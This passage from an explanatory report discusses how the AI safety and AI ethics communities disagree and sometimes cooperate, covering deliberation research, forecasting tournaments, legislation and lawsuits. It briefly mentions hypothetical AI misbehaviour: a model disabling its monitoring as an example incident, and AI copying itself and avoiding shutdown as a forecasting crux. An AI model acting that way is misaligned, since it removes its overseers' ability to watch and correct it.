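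A meeting between AI camps would mostly involve people with a stake in the result, and the evidence on such groups is less encouraging. In the results table of *How Deliberation Happens*, one stakeholder forum gained 0.08, compared with 0.13 for citizens in the same project. The other lost 0.07, while its citizen counterpart gained 0.29. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations* examines these 19 forums and three more. It associates poor results with stakeholder forums that strongly influence the decision, but its sample still includes very few stakeholder forums.

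The index also has a more basic problem. If two people's answers are unrelated on both considerations and policies, both correlations are near zero, so the gap is small and the pair counts as consistent. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026) reports that random answers give average scores of about 0.30 to 0.6, whereas Niemeyer and colleagues associated a random pattern with a score near 0. Only four of Niemeyer and colleagues' 19 forums finished above 0.6. A score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of consistency by itself, though this problem does not account for the increases in scores.

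The problem would matter in a study of AI, because safety and ethics may turn out to be unrelated viewpoints instead of opposed ones. Researchers could at least check their result against chance with *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), free software that can calculate the DRI with the original formula or an adjusted one and compare a group's score with the scores from shuffled answers.

### Different reasons for the same rule

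People sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the Pragmatists and Optimists on the Bloomfield Track as an example. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that people concerned with near-term risks and people concerned with long-term risks cooperate on selected measures while keeping their separate views. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible areas of overlap. They think even some critics who reject talk of existential risk might join in, though they call the chance "perhaps slim".

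Incident reporting, which requires developers to tell a regulator when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, looks like a good candidate for agreement. A safety researcher may want early warning of systems that evade control, and an ethics researcher may want a record of the people AI systems have harmed. Both can support a bill with the wording "Developers must report serious incidents", but their different reasons start to matter when somebody has to write the details.

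| Question | What the safety researcher may want | What the ethics researcher may want |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | A near miss in a laboratory, such as a model disabling its monitoring | A pattern of harm in ordinary use, such as a program that rejects disabled job applicants |
| Who can report one? | Developers' staff, who see failures first | Also the people affected and their unions |
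| Who can read the reports? | The regulator, since technical details could help attackers | Everyone, so that victims can seek compensation |
| Which reports come first? | Those that hint at a future catastrophe | Those where people are being hurt now |

The first two questions are fairly easy, because a law can include both kinds of incident and both kinds of reporter. The third involves a real conflict, which the two researchers could reduce by publishing summaries and keeping dangerous details confidential. The last question brings back the original disagreement, because a regulator with 20 inspectors cannot investigate everything at once. So the agreement should be enough to pass a law but will not settle how to enforce it.

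The philosopher Jeremy Waldron noticed the same difficulty with religious toleration, in an example Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss. Christians and secular liberals can both support toleration for their own reasons, but Waldron thinks they support different versions of it, and that the differences appear just when people need the principle to settle a dispute. Mediators reply that in their experience such agreements last if the parties work hard on them together. Separate reasons can even make an agreement sturdier. For example, ethics researchers would still want the reports if safety researchers stopped worrying about near misses.

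### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which AI safety and AI ethics researchers deal with the tension between their fields:

- **Radical confrontation** means trying to discredit the other side. It can reveal whose evidence counts as authoritative, but it often turns into personal attacks and drives newcomers away.
- **Disengagement** means refusing to discuss the tension, for example by telling people to focus on the technical work. It avoids friction and leaves stereotypes about the other field in place.
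- **Compartmentalised coexistence** means sharing conferences and committees without discussing the differences. One group handles fairness and the other handles alignment, and nobody handles problems that involve both.
- **Critical bridging** means stating the disagreements openly while working together where possible, for example by designing a test of AI systems together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, and distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems. Their own work focuses on problems that researchers in both fields complain about, such as opaque systems and poor benchmarks. They expect that working on these together will bring the communities closer later. This seems a sensible order, since two people can design a better benchmark without first settling how much future generations matter. But they chose to focus on problems partly for practical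 reasons. Studying how to connect communities or worldviews would have required anthropological or sociological research, which they left to others, so they have not shown that bridging worldviews fails.

### The case against bridging

Some political theorists think that seeking agreement can do harm. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's account, Chantal Mouffe sees conflict as a permanent part of politics and warns that appeals to rationality can hide violence. Iris Marion Young objected that when a forum asks everyone to speak for the common good, people easily mistake the interests of the powerful for it. Those with less power then have to set aside their particular complaints, and often the ways they express them, such as telling personal stories.

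Suppose a developer, a safety institute and the workers who label the developer's training data meet to find shared problems. They will probably discuss unreliable tests, which trouble both the developer and the institute, but they may not discuss the workers' pay, which only the workers see as a problem. The workers might gain more from a strike or a public accusation than from attending the meeting. This makes Emily Bender's refusal to cooperate easier to understand. Sætra and Danaher quote her view that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, partly because she considers them powerful latecomers who overlook earlier critics' work.

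Vague agreement also tends to favour whoever is already building. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that environmentalists may accept "responsible development" only because they expect irresponsible development otherwise. "Responsible AI" could work the same way. A company training a new model gives up nothing by agreeing that AI should be safe, and can keep training it while a committee discusses what "safe" means.

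Even agreement about the terms of a dispute can result from a campaign. Before a deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, opponents of the proposed model had portrayed it as a "politician's republic". People largely agreed on what the choice was about, and Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect this was because the campaign had made it a choice for or against the elite. After deliberation, people saw it mainly as a choice between a republic and the monarchy. AI companies would benefit similarly if everyone came to see AI policy as a choice between innovation and regulation.

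Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that the critics need some meta-consensus too. Mouffe wants people to treat opponents as adversaries instead of enemies, and rejects positions that involve subordinating others, so she also limits which views count as legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that people should be able to challenge such limits, especially when a conflict is about identity. They note that Martin Luther King demanded equal rights by appealing to the Declaration of Independence, whose values white Southerners claimed to share, so he could use shared terms and still engage in conflict. But they concede that the civil rights movement might have lost force if activists had accepted racist values as legitimate too early.

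Their proposal for keeping propaganda out of a debate suits AI less well. They would exclude any factual claim that rests only on research partisans conducted or funded, which rules out both climate scepticism funded by oil companies and the alarming forecasts of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental group. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI models comes from the companies that built them, because outsiders seldom have full access. Excluding this evidence would leave participants in a forum knowing less about the models, so it would be better to give independent researchers enough access to check it.

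The objection to vague agreement is weaker when an agreement obliges someone to act differently. Having to report incidents within a few days or pay a fine constrains a developer more than signing a statement about safety does. But precise rules do not answer Young's objection. If the workers had no part in writing the law, its definition of an incident may cover a model that disables its monitoring but not the trauma of labelling violent images all day.

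## What has happened when AI risk camps tried to work together?

Some people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate have tried to change each other's minds, but weeks or months of careful argument have moved them very little. Others have set their differences aside to pass or block a particular measure. These alliances have formed more easily, mostly to stop or limit something.

### Eight weeks of argument

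The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger of AI. In April and May 2023 the institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their dispute together. The dispute was over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

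Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. The participants read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

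| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

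Persuasion was only part of the reason for the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was partly because politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk attention after GPT-4 came out.

Neither misunderstanding nor different expectations about the next few years explained much of the gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually expected by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

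Such questions do little to bring the two sides closer because a person's estimate already averages over the answers they think possible. Suppose a concerned participant has an estimate of 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event did not happen, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. Since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, the participant expects no change on average. The two sides can expect an answer to bring them closer only if they give it different odds, so that one side is more surprised than the other.

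The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A breakthrough that reassured one group might therefore not change the other's views.

Most of the disagreement was about a more distant future. The two sides differed over how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

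None of this ruled out cooperation. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. But the institute recruited people for their views on catastrophe, so the project could not show whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers would have had a similar conversation.

Such limited changes in belief are fairly common in other fields too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether adversarial collaborations had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and for 41% the answer was complicated.

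### Forecasts since the experiment

The institute had already tried a larger version in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so their track records did not settle the disagreement.

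Since then, superforecasters have moved towards experts on a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a regular panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap. Superforecasters also expected general agreement that AGI exists slightly sooner than experts did, in 2047 rather than 2050.

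These superforecasters had not spent eight weeks in discussion with worried experts, so AI's progress may have done more than argument to change their views. A large impact need not be dangerous, though, and about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports similar forecasts of harm from experts and superforecasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance. The published medians for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity cover only the experts, who gave it a 10% chance by 2100 if AI advances rapidly and 2% if it advances slowly. The two groups may therefore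 still differ over extinction as they originally did.

### A joint text by rival forecasters

In April 2025, two widely read publications, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, gave opposite pictures of AI's future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote the first with others, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the second. That November, the five wrote an article together for the magazine Asterisk.

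The two sides still disagreed about the next decade. According to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the *AI 2027* side expected a radical transformation that might include superintelligence and swarms of machines collecting a star's energy. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual economic growth of the kind that followed earlier inventions.

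But they agreed on more than their titles suggest. All five thought that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that it would keep failing at some routine tasks for years, and that nobody had solved alignment. They did not want AI to control critical systems. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also thought that useful AI should spread through the economy, and that a company secretly using AI to build ever better AI would be dangerous.

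All five agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. This was their most useful agreement because it makes the dispute largely about whether and when such AI will arrive, a question that evidence can eventually settle.

The two sides' shared policies look like an incompletely theorised agreement, and their different reasons for supporting them could matter once an audit finds a problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejected the idea that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. After a worrying audit, someone who accepts that idea might want tighter controls, while someone who rejects it might want the project to stop.

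The text has not merged the two positions. In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still criticising technological determinists in their essay on the missing quadrant. Five people wrote down where they agreed, which is easier than getting two research communities to do so.

### The vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

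An unusual mix of people had opposed the measure. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians. According to Tran (2025) in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, helped mobilise opposition by calling the measure a giveaway to Silicon Valley. Democrats and civil-society groups opposed it too. These opponents shared the storyline that Congress should not shield large technology companies from the states, which suited people equally well whether they worried about children, wages, discrimination or extinction.

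The vote makes the alliance look larger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. The moratorium's opponents had not agreed on any rules for AI. Republican senator Josh Hawley has proposed compulsory audits of algorithms, and left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax". Tran sees the beginnings of a shared agenda in these proposals, but they address different problems.

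The alliance lasted at least long enough to succeed again in December 2025, when Congress left a similar measure out of its annual defence bill. President Trump then directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, where having a majority in Congress did little to help the alliance.

The camps reached a more substantive agreement in California. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large models submit safety plans and accept liability for harm. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. In Tran's account, SB 53 gave AI safety advocates recognition of catastrophic risk and gave other critics transparency and whistleblower protections. Developers got lighter duties than under SB 1047, and the law also included plans for a public computing fund. Anthropic supported it, but other large companies opposed it. Tran was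 arguing for such a coalition as well as describing one. Still, a law that each side can use is better evidence of cooperation than a shared objection.

### How early agreement becomes partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined an earlier period when the American parties agreed on AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates over AI laws in three states.

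The parties agreed in general terms. Among the legislators, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about how to respond, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. The division also depended on who was using AI. When the police used it, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

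The laws show how a bill could lose the support of one party.

| Law | What legislators argued about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: an addition to the 2019 law | Reporting applicants' race to the state | Some Republicans opposed |
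| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several risks, in schools as well as policing | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan reaction: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to. In the Colorado insurance case, the debate was about racial discrimination. Civil rights and consumer groups opposed the insurance industry, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the restrictions on facial recognition, and the bill covered schools, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about the police. The researchers call this choice of policy area "subsystem shopping".

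Idaho reached unanimity by weakening the bill, which originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to correct, the bill's Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept public access to the software's data and documents. The bill also had the support of the powerful bail insurance industry, which would lose business if judges released more people without bail. This looks like another coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, combining concern for civil liberties with the interests of a threatened industry.

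An alliance between AI safety and AI ethics could face the same temptation. A law about losing control of AI may still be new enough for both Republicans and Democrats to accept, but a law about discriminatory hiring software immediately reminds people of old arguments about race. Safety advocates could win Republican votes by leaving discrimination out, and ethics researchers would then have good reason to feel used.

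Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to avoid a stronger one. Their evidence is limited because only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered, all before ChatGPT existed. They also studied only bills that passed, and bills that failed may have divided the parties in other ways.

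### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

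The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although all three had signed the extinction statement of May 2023. The 2023 statement was a warning, so they could sign it without changing what their companies did, whereas this one called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

The statement's short introduction listed worries ranging from people losing their economic value and civil liberties to national security threats and extinction. People could therefore sign for different reasons while sharing the storyline that companies were racing towards something dangerous that the public had never agreed to. An ethics researcher could share that storyline too, but the demand itself included nothing about systems already in use.

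The signatories did not say how to recognise superintelligence before someone builds it, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to enforce a ban in countries that refused it. Signing committed nobody to later work, so we cannot tell from the list of names whether the alliance lasted. Bannon took part in both this campaign and the one against the moratorium, which suggests some continuity, but one person's involvement in two campaigns is not enough to call the alliance an advocacy coalition.

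### Environmental organisations and "justice"

Environmental groups have entered the AI debate mainly because AI consumes energy, water and minerals. In *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, Low (2026) analysed eight of their publications and interviewed staff at organisations such as Greenpeace International, Friends of the Earth and the Green Web Foundation.

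Low found that the idea of "justice" connected climate, energy and digital-rights groups. In their storyline, the same powerful companies exploit the same vulnerable communities through pollution, mining and surveillance. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement with 15 demands for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Low links this work to Hajer's account of storylines and discourse coalitions.

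The groups still disagree about using AI. The Swedish branch of the World Wildlife Fund wrote hopefully about AI's role in a green transformation, while others stressed its drawbacks and the power of the largest companies. Some smaller organisations may care more about what AI can do for them this year than about emissions from a distant data centre. The people Low interviewed wanted to agree on core points and set other matters aside, partly because they feared companies would "divide and conquer" them.

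A long list of signatories can also reflect the thinking of only a few people. At many organisations the position on AI starts with one or two technically minded employees, and smaller groups often follow whichever organisation moved first. One interviewee complained that a couple of individuals could end up representing the whole sector. This makes it hard to say how firmly the 130 organisations support their demands, or how many would keep working on them if those employees left.

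Low interviewed no AI safety organisations for this study of energy and climate. One interviewee remembered earlier meetings about AI where people discussed racial bias, inequality and even the collapse of the world, with little room for climate change. Safety and environmental groups might still both want to limit very large data centres, safety groups because of what companies train there and environmental groups because of how much electricity the centres use.

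### The companies' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

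Kayser-Bril argued that talk of extinction serves the companies, but in this case their opponents are using it against them. A campaigner who thinks the warnings are marketing can still quote them in court, because the relevant fact there is that the executives said them.

The plaintiffs can demand a halt without agreeing on when development could safely resume, or on whether extinction matters more than the harm AI already does. The suit is less than a month old, so it is too early to tell whether they will stay together. They have more holding them together than people who sign a petition, because a lawsuit requires money, evidence and joint decisions for as long as it lasts.

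### Leaving the companies or staying

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about where to work. On 8 October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to people whose fears he largely shares. A month earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) covered the resignation and also reported the views of Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic as its alignment science lead. Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

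The case for safety researchers staying at an AI company is that it will build its next model anyway, and will do so more carefully if some of its staff understand the danger. Others argue for leaving because respected safety researchers help a company recruit, reassure governments and improve its products. Which argument is stronger depends partly on who would replace a researcher who left. If the replacement would be nearly as careful, leaving reduces safety only slightly. If the company would not replace the researcher, it might lose the one person who would have objected to a dangerous release.

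The choice also affects which alliances each of them can form. A researcher who has left can campaign for a ban on superintelligence or give evidence for Public Citizen, either of which would be hard to do while keeping the job.
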